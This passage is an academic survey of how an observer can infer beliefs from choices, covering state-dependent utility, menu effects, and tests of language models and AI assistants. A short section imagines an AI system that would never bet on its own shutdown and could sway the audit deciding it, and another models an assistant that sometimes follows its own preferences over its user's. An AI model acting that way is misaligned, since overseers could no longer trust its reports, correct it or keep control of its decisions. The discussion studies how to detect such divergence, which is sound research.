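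| Husband | Utility of $x$ if she dies | Belief that she will live | Savage's condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | Which event he stakes a prize on does not depend on the prize |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 2/3 | He ranks outcomes in the same order in every state |
| Devastated | the same for every $x$ | 1/2 | None |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | None |

The cautious husband would lose his taste for risk without his wife's support, so he values a prize of x at √x if she dies and at x if she lives. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. He can bet on winning 100 if she dies, or on winning 100 if she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up. The first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the second. With a prize of 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he takes the first. An observer who used only the large prize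 would conclude that he thinks his wife's death is less likely than an event to which he gives one chance in ten. With both prizes, the observer would find no consistent ranking of events.

If his wife died, the ascetic would give up worldly things and come to regard money as a burden. He still prefers more money to less when he gets it whether she lives or dies, because he thinks she will probably live. But he would rather have a prize depend on something impossible than on her death. Read literally, his bets mean that he considers her death less likely than an impossible event, which no probability function allows.

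With these two husbands, the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. The devastated husband, to whom nothing would matter if his wife died, passes all of Savage's tests, so the observer gets no such warning. He won't pay a cent for a ticket that pays out if she dies, and the observer concludes that he thinks her death impossible, though he gives it a probability of one half. Baccelli gives a political version. An expert is convinced that a certain candidate will win, but thinks this would be so disastrous that no winnings could matter afterwards. The expert therefore bets nothing on that candidate, and a client who copies the expert's bets will bet against the candidate the expert expects to win.

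If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. If he pays $q$ for a ticket that pays 1 if she lives, he expects to gain 0.5 × (1 − $q$) from her living and to lose 0.5 × ½ × $q$ from her dying. These are equal at $q$ = 2/3, so his bets imply odds of two to one in her favour even though he believes the odds are even. (Scoring rules and Karni's lottery mechanism also give two thirds.) Mrs Smith might well agree to an operation at two to one that she would refuse at even odds.

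His bets give a wrong measure of his beliefs only because an extra dollar would be worth less to him if she died. Grief alone would not cause this error, because he would suffer it whichever bet he had taken. Adding any fixed loss to his utility if she dies therefore leaves every comparison between bets unchanged.

### Why more bets do not help

The downhearted husband's case generalises to every agent that maximises expected utility. Let $P$ be the agent's belief and $u_s$ its utility in state $s$. Pick any positive number $a(s)$ for each state, multiply each probability by it, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and divide the utilities by the same number:

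$$P'(s)=\frac{a(s)P(s)}{\sum_t a(t)P(t)},\qquad u'_s(x)=\frac{u_s(x)}{a(s)}.$$

In the new expected utility of an act $f$, each $a(s)$ cancels:

$$\sum_s P'(s)\,u'_s(f(s))=\frac{1}{\sum_t a(t)P(t)}\sum_s P(s)\,u_s(f(s)).$$

The right-hand side is the old expected utility divided by a positive constant that is the same for every act. The agent therefore ranks all acts as before and makes the same choice from every menu. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives the same result for choices between policies. A similar ambiguity arises when an observer watches an agent act over many steps.

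For the downhearted husband, setting $a$ to 1 if his wife lives and ½ if she dies changes even odds to two to one and makes money equally valuable in both states. Other values of $a$ give other accounts of his beliefs and values, but each row below predicts exactly the same bets.

| Belief that she will live | Value of a dollar if she dies, relative to one if she lives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/18 |
| 50% | 1/2 |
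| 67% | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 |

When a bettor cares about the outcome, his bets reveal hardly anything about his beliefs. If Mr Smith will stake money on an event, he must give it some positive probability, but Baccelli argues that we can't safely conclude anything else, not even that he thinks one event more likely than another. A refusal to bet doesn't show that he gives the event zero probability, because the devastated husband refuses even though he thinks the event possible.

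Ramsey's method has the same problem. It tests whether an agent considers a proposition fifty-fifty by checking whether he minds swapping the prize for its being true with the prize for its being false. Suppose the downhearted husband gives his wife a one-third chance of living, and a prize is worth half as much to him if she dies. A prize if she lives is then worth 1/3 to him, and a prize if she dies is worth 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. He would not mind the swap, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks the odds are even. Ramsey did require that the agent not care whether the proposition is true, but the observer can't tell from the swap whether the agent meets that requirement.

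### Is it only a convention?

The case against identifying beliefs from choices alone has four premises.

1. The observer sees only choices between acts, and the agent cannot influence the states.
2. The agent maximises expected utility, with some belief and some utility function that may depend on the state.
3. Any other belief that gives positive probability to the same states fits all of those choices equally well, if paired with a suitable utility function.
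4. Nothing in the choices favours the account in which utility is the same in every state.

The choices therefore do not identify the belief. The third premise follows from the algebra above. The fourth holds because Savage's conditions guarantee that a state-independent account exists, but not that it is the right one, as the case of the downhearted husband shows.

Many theorists have accepted all this and thought it harmless. They treat state-independent utility as a convention for splitting the agent's values into two factors, like measuring heights from sea level. Since every account predicts the same bets, they reason, the observer may as well use the simplest. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes this view and rejects it.

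An observer can assume that dollars have the same utility in every state, or just as simply that euros do, but the two assumptions can lead to different inferred beliefs. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) illustrates this with an example from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a trader spends only dollars and thinks the euro, now worth one dollar, is equally likely to stay at that value or double tomorrow. An observer who offers prizes in dollars will infer that the trader gives doubling a probability of one half. An observer who offers prizes in euros will infer two thirds, because a euro buys the trader twice as much if it doubles. The trader's choices satisfy Savage's conditions in both currencies, and assuming state-independent utility doesn't determine which currency to use.

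This convention can also harm people who rely on it. Mrs Smith wants her husband's opinion for her own decision, so predicting his next bet is no use to her. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who consults a property expert about future house prices. Psychologists who study wishful thinking have the same difficulty. Suppose a voter thinks both sides are equally likely to win an election, but would enjoy money half as much if the other side won. The voter will bet as if their own side had a two-thirds chance, and the psychologists would record this as overconfidence.

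An observer who cares only about the agent's behaviour can still make mistakes if that behaviour includes more than bets. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that an employer who attributes the wrong pair of belief and utility to a worker may write a contract that leads the worker to act against the employer's interest. For example, a worker might think a project has a one-half chance of success, value money half as much if it fails, and not otherwise care whether it succeeds. The worker can make success certain at a personal cost of $40. A bonus $b$ for success is worth $b/2$ without this effort and $b$ − 40 with it, so any bonus above $80 is enough to induce the effort. But the employer has inferred from bets that the worker believes success has a two-thirds chance and values money equally either way. The employer therefore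 compares $2b/3$ with $b$ − 40 and offers more than $120.

The errors in belief and utility cancel as long as the worker only bets, but not when the worker can change the odds. So state-independent utility is only a convention when predicting bets on events the agent can't control, but a substantive assumption for almost everything else. That assumption is often reasonable, for instance when a stranger bets on a coin toss, but it clearly isn't for Mr Smith.

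### Hypothetical preferences

In their 1980 working paper *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler no longer relied on choices alone. The observer offers Mr Smith real bets, but also asks him to compare imaginary situations, such as "she has lived and you have won nothing" and "she has died and you have won $1 million", and lotteries over them. The probabilities in each lottery are given, so he doesn't need his own belief about the operation to compare them.

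Suppose the downhearted husband says that "she lives, no prize" is as good as a 99.8% chance of "she lives, $1 million" and a 0.2% chance of "she dies, no prize". He also says that "she dies, $1 million" is as good as a 0.1% chance of the best outcome and a 99.9% chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the prize adds 0.002 to his utility if she lives and 0.001 if she dies. In his real bets, he gives a prize twice as much weight if she lives. The difference in the prize's utility fully explains the difference in weight, so he must think she is equally likely to live or die.

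For this to work, both his real and his imaginary preferences must follow expected utility, and they must agree within each state. If he prefers one lottery ticket to another in the event of his wife's death, he must also prefer it in the imaginary comparison. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later note with the same title, derives a belief from these conditions. Baccelli finds that the method works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It shows that the devastated husband refuses to bet because he would not care about the money, but it can't recover the probability he gives to his wife's death.

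The drawback is that nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife having lived and having died. A milder version would ask him only to compare lotteries with the same chance of survival, which he could at least imagine choosing between if he believed that chance. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) used preferences under a hypothetical probability in this way. Baccelli notes that these restricted comparisons do not make the belief unique. This is because, with the chance of survival held constant, they amount to another set of bets, and the same reweighting applies.

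Baccelli concludes that if an agent cannot influence the events, any complete solution must use preferences that the agent's choices do not reveal. But an observer willing to rely on Mr Smith's answers about imaginary cases could simply ask him for the odds. The best reply is that the questions about imaginary cases concern only his tastes, while the evidence about his belief still comes partly from bets he has to pay for. This helps if he is more likely to misstate his medical opinion than to misdescribe what money means to him.

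### Bettors who can change the odds

Jacques Drèze, a Belgian economist, still inferred beliefs only from choices, but dropped the assumption that the agent can't influence the outcome. His example was an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If the archer wins $100 for a miss, he has a reason to miss on purpose, so the bet doesn't reveal how good he thinks he is. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term they also use when householders grow careless once they have fire insurance. Drèze realised that he could use moral hazard to separate belief from utility.

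Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, considers a manager who can lobby for or against the promotion of a colleague's employee, which lets her set its probability anywhere from one quarter to three quarters. The observer sees her bets but not her lobbying. To see how her influence helps the observer, suppose that money is worth half as much to her if the promotion goes through. She then lobbies for the promotion if a bet pays her more than twice as much with it as without it, and against it if the bet pays less than twice as much.

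The observer can detect this in her trades. Just above the point where she changes sides, she will give up $1.50 without the promotion for one more dollar with it, but just below that point she will give up only about $0.17. The rate jumps where she is indifferent to the decision, so the observer can infer that $2 with the promotion is worth $1 without it. Correcting both rates for this gives odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, which correspond to the probabilities she can bring about, three quarters and one quarter. Reweighting can't produce another account that fits her trades, because the same multipliers would have to work for both probabilities.

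This requires that lobbying cost her nothing, or at least the same in either direction. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli also points to an assumption usually left unstated, that her utility in a given state doesn't change with the bet she has taken. She must also be able to bring about as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini thought it was enough that the agent can influence the probability of every state, but Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states. Suppose the agent can change all three probabilities but always keeps the first and third equal, at $p$, $1-2p$ and $p$. Then the probabilities $p/2$, $1-2p$ and $3p/2$ fit the same bets if the utilities in the three states are multiplied by 2, 1 and 2/3.

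Baccelli's other objection is more damaging. The observer learns that the manager thinks the promotion has a three-quarters chance if she lobbies for it and a one-quarter chance if she lobbies against it. Her bets don't reveal how likely she thinks it is if she does nothing, which is probably what the observer wanted to know. They don't even show that she has any influence, because an optimist who has none, but judges every bet by the most favourable of a range of probabilities, would bet the same way.

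This resemblance also shows that influence isn't necessary. Some agents have a range of probabilities and judge each bet by whichever is worst for it, as in the previous section. They too use different probabilities for different bets, so under the same assumptions their choices can identify the whole range. An observer may therefore be able to identify the beliefs of an agent with many probabilities but never those of an agent with only one. Even then, the range may partly reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

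None of this applies to the Mrs Smith example, because her husband isn't performing the operation and can't affect its outcome. In their survey of the field, Drèze and Rustichini accept that choices don't identify beliefs in games against nature, where the agent cannot affect the state. They say elsewhere in the survey that "this approach is of no use" for the weather or the state of the economy.

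### Betting on something else

Tsakas has the agent bet on a related question in which it has no stake. Suppose a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She is indifferent between going without insurance and buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both cases, this would mean she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she would much rather have money if he were well enough to enjoy it with her.

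Suppose a woman's husband takes part in a drug trial without knowing it. She knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. The observer asks her to bet on whether he got the drug. One set of bets counts only if he recovers, and another counts only if he doesn't. Within each set, his health is the same whichever he got, so money has the same value to her whether she wins or loses. Ordinary methods of inferring her beliefs from her bets therefore work.

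Suppose these bets show that she puts the chance that he got the drug at 0.80 if he recovers and at 0.40 if he doesn't. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 0.50. If $r$ is her overall probability that he recovers, then

$$0.80\,r+0.40\,(1-r)=0.50,$$

which gives $r$ = 0.25. The chance that he recovers after a placebo is then 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, out of a 0.50 chance of a placebo, or 10%. A placebo should make no difference to his health, so 10% is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. It follows from her insurance choice that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

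Tsakas calls the drug a *proxy* and sets four conditions for one.

- Once the agent knows the state, it has no stake in the proxy. This would fail if the drug had nasty side effects.
- Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves the agent's original belief unchanged. A placebo effect would violate this, which is why the husband must not know about the trial.
- The agent accepts the announced probability of the proxy, here 50%.
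- The agent thinks the proxy and the state are related. With more than two states, its beliefs about the proxy in each state must be linearly independent.

The observer can test only the last of these from choices, and only by assuming the first. In an earlier version of the paper, *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) adds that choices can sometimes refute the other three but never confirm them. The method therefore replaces one untestable assumption with three. Tsakas defends the exchange by comparing proxies to the instrumental variables economists use to estimate causes, which also rest on assumptions the researcher picks because they are easier to believe. In the drug trial, it is far more plausible that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, given his current health, than that she values money equally whether he recovers or not.

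There usually won't be a drug trial to serve as a proxy, but Tsakas shows how an observer can make one. In Mr Smith's case, the observer could ask other surgeons whether the operation will succeed, and put a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no. The observer then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. If it is green, the observer tells Mr Smith what share of the green balls are meaningless and has him bet on whether the drawn ball is meaningless, again with separate bets for each outcome of the operation. The method only requires Mr Smith to think that the other surgeons know something about whether the operation will succeed.

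However, when the proxy is only weakly informative about the state, small changes in the reported probabilities can change the result a lot. If the wife's two probabilities for the drug were 0.52 and 0.48, the same calculation would put the probability of her husband's recovery at 48%. If the second were 0.50 instead, the result would be zero. People rarely report probabilities that precisely, so the observer needs a proxy that the agent considers quite informative. No proxy will work for the devastated husband, since he doesn't care about winning any bet that pays only if his wife has died.

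### An AI system with a stake

An AI system could be in the devastated husband's position. Suppose a developer has it bet on whether it will be shut down after an audit, and rewards it with something it wants but can use only while it is running. It would bet nothing on a shutdown, however likely it thought one was. A preference for staying on would not by itself distort its bets, as long as the reward were worth as much to it after a shutdown as before. If it could influence the audit, it would also be in the archer's position.

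Testing a system's choices for consistency would not settle what it believes. Andrews notes that the test for a single belief and utility function extends to state-dependent utility. But if the system's choices pass the extended test with one belief, they also pass with any other belief that gives positive probability to the same states. If the payment were worth less to the system after a shutdown, the developer could use a proxy. If the payment were worth nothing after a shutdown, the developer would first have to find one that the system still cared about.

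## When adding an option changes the choice

In the last two sections, the agent mostly faced one bet at a time, and the observer varied its price or the event it paid on. An observer can also vary the other options. A shopper who takes an apple from a bowl of apples, pears and plums should still take the apple after someone removes the plums. More generally, an agent that chooses an option from a menu should still choose it after other options are removed. Economists, following Amartya Sen, call this requirement *condition alpha*.

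The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is a close relative. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y from a menu containing x. As Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, the two conditions are equivalent if the agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu. Suppose an agent broke the weak axiom, picking x from one menu and y from another when both menus contained both options. By condition alpha it would then have to pick x from the menu {x, y}, and also y, which is impossible. Both conditions hold exactly when one fixed ranking of the options accounts for every choice. (The tests on budget choices played the same role, with prices.)

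The ranking need not reflect preference. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses among job candidates by taking the top file from an alphabetical pile, without reading any of them. These choices satisfy condition alpha because they follow a fixed ranking, alphabetical order.

### The diner and the frog legs

The best-known violation of condition alpha comes from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. When the menu also includes frog legs, the same diner chooses steak. Since steak is on both menus and the diner chooses it from the longer one, condition alpha requires the diner to choose it from the shorter one too.

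The diner may be perfectly sensible. Suppose steak is worth 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one, while salmon is worth 5 from either. The diner's prior belief that the kitchen is good is 0.4, and the diner thinks that 60% of good kitchens and 10% of bad ones serve frog legs. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the kitchen is good becomes

$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1}=0.8$$

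if frog legs are on the menu, and

$$\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.9}\approx0.23$$

if they aren't. Steak is therefore worth 8 on the long menu and about 2.3 on the short one, against 5 for salmon. The diner's tastes have stayed the same, and only the belief about the kitchen has changed.

An observer who knows these utilities can infer from the two orders that the diner's belief is below 0.5 without frog legs on the menu and above 0.5 with them. By replacing salmon with better and worse dishes, the observer can find the exact values of steak on the two menus, 2.3 and 8. If the observer doesn't know how much the diner likes good steak, each value is the product of a belief and an unknown utility, as with the umbrella. But the utility is the same on both menus, so the belief with frog legs is about 3.5 times the belief without them. Since the belief with frog legs can't be above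 1, the belief without them can't be above 0.29.

### Other explanations for the same reversal

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) credits the explanation from kitchen quality to Sen, who spoke of the "epistemic value of the menu". In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The diner example supports this. Condition alpha seems compelling as long as "steak" means the same thing on both menus, and whether it does depends on what the diner is trying to get.

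Manners can produce the same pattern. Sen describes a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy. The guest takes the small slice when the choice is between small and medium, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered. Similarly, if someone else is paying for dinner, the diner may avoid steak when it is the most expensive dish, but order it when the menu also includes frog legs at a higher price.

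Or the diner may not have noticed every dish. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) model limited attention by assuming that removing an overlooked option doesn't change which other options the agent notices. Under this assumption, the diner must have noticed the frog legs on the long menu, because removing them changed the order, and must have preferred steak to them. But the two orders don't show whether the diner prefers steak or salmon. The diner could prefer steak and have overlooked it on the short menu, or prefer salmon and have overlooked it on the long one.

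Finally, frog legs could make steak look better. In the *attraction effect*, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982, a decoy that is worse in every respect than one option, but not than the other, makes people more likely to choose the first. Frog legs would be such a decoy if they were more expensive and less filling than the steak but more filling than the salmon. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives this effect from an agent that ranks options on each attribute and gives the attributes unequal attention. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes the opposite, a *repulsion effect*, in which the decoy helps the other option. Because a decoy can help either option, an explanation that relies on one should specify in advance which option it will help.

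An observer who can change the circumstances can separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What should stop frog legs from changing the order |
|---|---|
| Learning about the kitchen | The diner already knows whether the kitchen cooks them |
| Manners | The diner orders unseen and pays the bill |
| Limited attention | The waiter points out every dish |
| Decoy | A speciality that doesn't compare badly with steak replaces them |

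The observer could also have the diner bet on whether the kitchen will pass an inspection. If the diner is learning from the menu, the betting odds on a good kitchen should rise from about 0.3:1 without frog legs to 4:1 with them, and none of the other explanations predicts this. The test works even if money is worth more to the diner in one state than in the other, because that difference would multiply both odds by the same factor and leave their ratio at 13.5. The observer can therefore learn how strongly the diner takes frog legs to indicate a good kitchen, even without knowing how likely the diner thinks a good kitchen is under either menu.

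This works only if the value of money in each state is the same on both menus. If the diner's tastes can change with the menu in any way, no choices can establish what the diner believes. On the long menu, steak is worth about 8 both to a diner with a belief of 0.8 who values good steak at 10 and to a diner with a belief of 0.23 whose value for it has jumped to 35. Kalai and colleagues show that any pattern of choice can be explained by some set of rankings, each applied to certain menus. They suggest preferring explanations that use few rankings. The diner needs two, while for large numbers of options nearly every possible pattern needs one fewer than there are options. But the explanation with the fewest rankings isn't always the right one. For the polite guest choosing among eight slices, it uses three rankings, and Kalai and colleagues concede that it is far from the intuitive explanation.

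### Choosing between menus

If the diner must instead book before seeing the menu, the observer can find out what the diner *expects* to learn from it. Booking a salmon dinner is worth 5 to the diner, and booking a steak dinner is worth 4. Booking a table where the diner can order either dish, after seeing whether the restaurant serves frog legs, is worth 5.9, because the diner expects to see frog legs 30% of the time and order steak worth 8, and otherwise to order salmon worth 5. A diner who expected to learn nothing from the menu would value this table at 5, the same as the salmon dinner.

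David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979. His menus contained plain prizes, so an agent that expected its tastes to change would look the same as one that expected to learn something. In 2014, Dillenberger and colleagues used menus of acts, which are options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. They proved that if outcomes have the same utility in every state, choices between these menus identify the beliefs an agent expects it might end up with and how likely it thinks each one is.

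The booking example shows how this works. Replace salmon with a dish worth a known amount $k$. The table is then worth

$$0.3\max(8,k)+0.7\max(2.3,k).$$

When $k$ is below 2.3, raising it slightly doesn't change this value. Between 2.3 and 8, the value rises by 0.7 times the increase in $k$, and above 8 it rises by the full increase. If the observer knows that good steak is worth 10, dividing the values of $k$ at the two kinks by 10 gives the diner's possible beliefs, 0.23 and 0.8. The changes in slope at the kinks give the probabilities of those beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3. The average of the beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is the prior, 0.4.

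Agents sometimes prefer not to have some information or options. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, considers people who enjoy holding certain beliefs, such as investors who don't check their portfolios when they expect bad news. In the model, an agent chooses between plans that make its later menu depend on the state, so seeing the menu gives it information about the state, as it did for the diner. Suppose a donor wants to find out how much of a gift will reach the recipient, but also wants to commit beforehand to an amount for each possible answer. This suggests that the donor wants the information but expects to distort it. Salonia proves that such choices can identify the agent's prior belief, its tastes and how it distorts information, provided that the agent foresees its own distortions.

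### When the observer gets the menu wrong

These inferences assume that the observer knows what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

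The robot assumes that people choose better options more often. It takes the probability of choosing $x$ from a set $C$ to be

$$\frac{e^{\beta r(x)}}{\sum_{y\in C}e^{\beta r(y)}},$$

where $r$ is the value of each option to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 2 more to the shopper than the dull one or 2 less. If it puts both packs in $C$, then after seeing the purchase it is 88% sure that the shopper prefers the flashy one. If it includes only the flashy pack, it learns nothing and stays at 50%.

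In simulations, Freedman and colleagues had a robot infer a person's preferences from their route across a grid with patches of lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of available routes. The average loss was about zero when the robot's set and the person's actual set partly overlapped and both contained the best route. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's routes and a better one. It rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when only the robot's set contained the best route and the person's set included routes missing from the robot's. In the worst cases, the person chose the better of two terrible routes, and every other route in the robot's set was better than the one chosen. The robot then inferred that the person liked lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth.

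Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and the robot is as likely to assume one set as the other. They suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst case less likely. That seems sensible, but the inference can still be wrong. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed a larger set that included a route avoiding the lava. The robot inferred badly wrong preferences and lost 0.67.

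### An assistant that misreads the menu

The agent can be wrong about the menu too. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI assistant that may misread each menu before recommending one option. It can overlook options or recommend something that isn't on offer. A user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on some subject may get one from a political science journal. The user sees the recommendations but not how the assistant interpreted the request.

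Kops and Tsakas make one assumption about the misreading, which they call *monotonicity*: if one menu contains another, the assistant's reading of the larger menu also contains its reading of the smaller one. Suppose the assistant recommends salmon from a short menu and steak from a longer menu that includes everything on the short one. It must have had salmon in mind when reading the short menu, and therefore also when reading the long one, so it ranks steak above salmon. Recommendations fit the model exactly when such comparisons never form a cycle. The user can learn nothing about the assistant's ranking beyond these comparisons and what follows from chaining them together. An assistant whose preferences differ from the user's can therefore still give recommendations that all suit the user.

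To identify the full ranking, Kops and Tsakas need a stronger assumption, that the assistant's reading of one menu contains its reading of another *only* if the first menu contains the second. They prove that, at worst, the assistant then swaps the names of the options. For example, it might read "salmon" as steak, "steak" as frog legs and "frog legs" as salmon. If it likes salmon best, it will recommend salmon from a menu of steak and frog legs. The user can work out the swaps from menus with a single option, and then recover the ranking. If the assistant, given one of its own readings as a menu, would also read that menu correctly, there are no swaps, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom.

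Such a misreading could explain the diner's behavior if the diner preferred steak but failed to see it on the short menu. One more observation would rule this out. Suppose the diner orders steak when it is the only dish. The diner then sees steak on that menu and, by monotonicity, on every other menu that includes it. Choosing salmon from the short menu would therefore show a preference for salmon over steak, which contradicts the comparison above. The extra observation would not rule out Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's version, in which a longer menu can distract the diner from dishes on the shorter one. An AI system may well get distracted in the same way, so monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it looks.

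### An assistant with two sets of preferences

The menu would also affect the choices of an assistant that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) assumes that the assistant follows the user's preferences with probability $k$ and its own otherwise. Choices under each set of preferences follow Luce's rule, in which every option has a fixed weight and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight on the menu. Under either set, the odds between two options are therefore the same on every menu that contains both. Economists often call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a name they also use for condition alpha.

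In Suleymanov's example, with the options renamed, the user weights hotels A, B and C in the ratio 3:2:1. The assistant weights them 1:2:3 and follows the user half the time.

| | A, B, C on the full menu | A, B when C is gone |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| Assistant's own preferences | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Assistant as observed | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The assistant is equally likely to choose A or B from the full menu, but favours B once C is removed, because it often picks C when it follows its own preferences. Its choices of A or B from the full menu therefore come mostly from occasions when it followed the user, who prefers A. Suleymanov proves that a mixture like this always changes the odds between some pair of options, unless the two sets of preferences match or the assistant always follows the same set.

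An observer who sees both the assistant's choices and the user's can calculate $k$ from such a change. Write $r$ for the assistant's observed probabilities and $h$ for the user's, with subscripts for the full and the short menu. Then

$$k=\frac{r_F(A)\,r_S(B)-r_F(B)\,r_S(A)}{r_F(A)\,h_S(B)+h_F(A)\,r_S(B)-r_F(B)\,h_S(A)-h_F(B)\,r_S(A)}.$$

Here this is 1/45 divided by 2/45, or one half. The observer can then subtract the user's half of the choices to find the assistant's own preferences. But if the assistant's choices match the user's, the observer can't tell whether it shares the user's preferences or has quite different ones and always obeys. The difference matters because in the second case even a small lapse in obedience could be harmful.

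Without data on the user, the observer can still recover both sets of preferences in almost all cases, provided there are at least four options and the odds vary between menus. But the observer can't tell from the choices which set is the user's and which is the assistant's. Suppose an assistant follows its user three quarters of the time. If the two swapped preferences, an assistant that followed its user only a quarter of the time would make exactly the same choices.

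The model makes two testable predictions. The formula must give the same $k$ for every pair of options whose odds change, and adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. An attraction effect strong enough to raise an existing option's probability would refute the model. These tests matter because an assistant's odds may change with the menu for other reasons.

### Menu and order effects in language models

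Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to newer models that reason before answering. All of them favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and their preferences almost never formed a cycle.

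Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this on an index where 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.92, where the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, down to 0.12, where they changed by a factor of about 15. Order also mattered, and when both investments were identical, several models put nearly all their probability on one of the two letters labelling them. These effects rarely changed which investment a model favoured unless it was close to indifferent. An observer could therefore trust the models' rankings more than the strength of preference implied by their odds.

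The diner learned something about the steak from seeing frog legs on the menu, but a bad investment probably gives a model no new information about the others, because the question already states their return and risk. The questions also didn't describe any user's preferences. An observer who applied Suleymanov's model to these choices could mistake an effect of the options listed for a conflict between a user and an assistant.

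The same problem arises when a model reports probabilities. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option it is given. They used it to classify short texts, such as questions from bank customers, and measured the odds of the correct label against the most probable wrong one. Adding an unrelated news topic typically changed these odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, somewhat more than they varied between identical requests, even though Jev gave the topic a probability of at most 0.1%. When the list had 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of almost 3.

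Constant odds are not always the right standard. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, Luce's rule predicted that the correct label's probability would fall from 66% to about 49%. It fell only to 64%, because the paraphrase drew most of its probability from the wrong label. That is roughly how a sensible belief should change, since rewording a wrong answer doesn't make it more likely to be right. They found no attraction effect, as the added option lowered the probability of the wrong label it resembled, and lowered it more when it came first on the list.

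Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the influence of the list. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list.

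## When the best choice depends on what other agents do or know

A diner can learn about a kitchen from its menu, and an agent can learn about a bet from the fact that someone offers it. Suppose an agent puts the chance of an event at 0.6, and a stranger offers to sell it a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if the event happens. The price looks good. But the agent thinks that half of all sellers know the outcome and sell only if the event will not happen, while the rest always sell. It would therefore get this offer half the time if the event were going to happen, and every time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, its belief after the offer is

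$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1}\approx0.43,$$

so it refuses. An observer who used the price bounds for a single agent would conclude that its belief had been at most 0.50 all along.

Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. The people most eager to make a deal often know something that makes it a bad one for the other side. An observer can correct for this by finding out what share of sellers the agent thinks are informed. If the agent thinks half of them are, its refusal at 0.50 shows only that its earlier belief was below two thirds. A purchase is stronger evidence than usual, because an agent with the same view of sellers that buys at 0.40 must have started above 0.57. If the observer doesn't know what share the agent expects, a refusal shows almost nothing, because even an agent nearly sure of the event would refuse if it thought nearly every seller was informed.

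An experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing prices at random, as in the procedures for finding a switching price. This works only if the agent believes that the draw is random and that the experimenter isn't using inside knowledge to choose which bets to offer.

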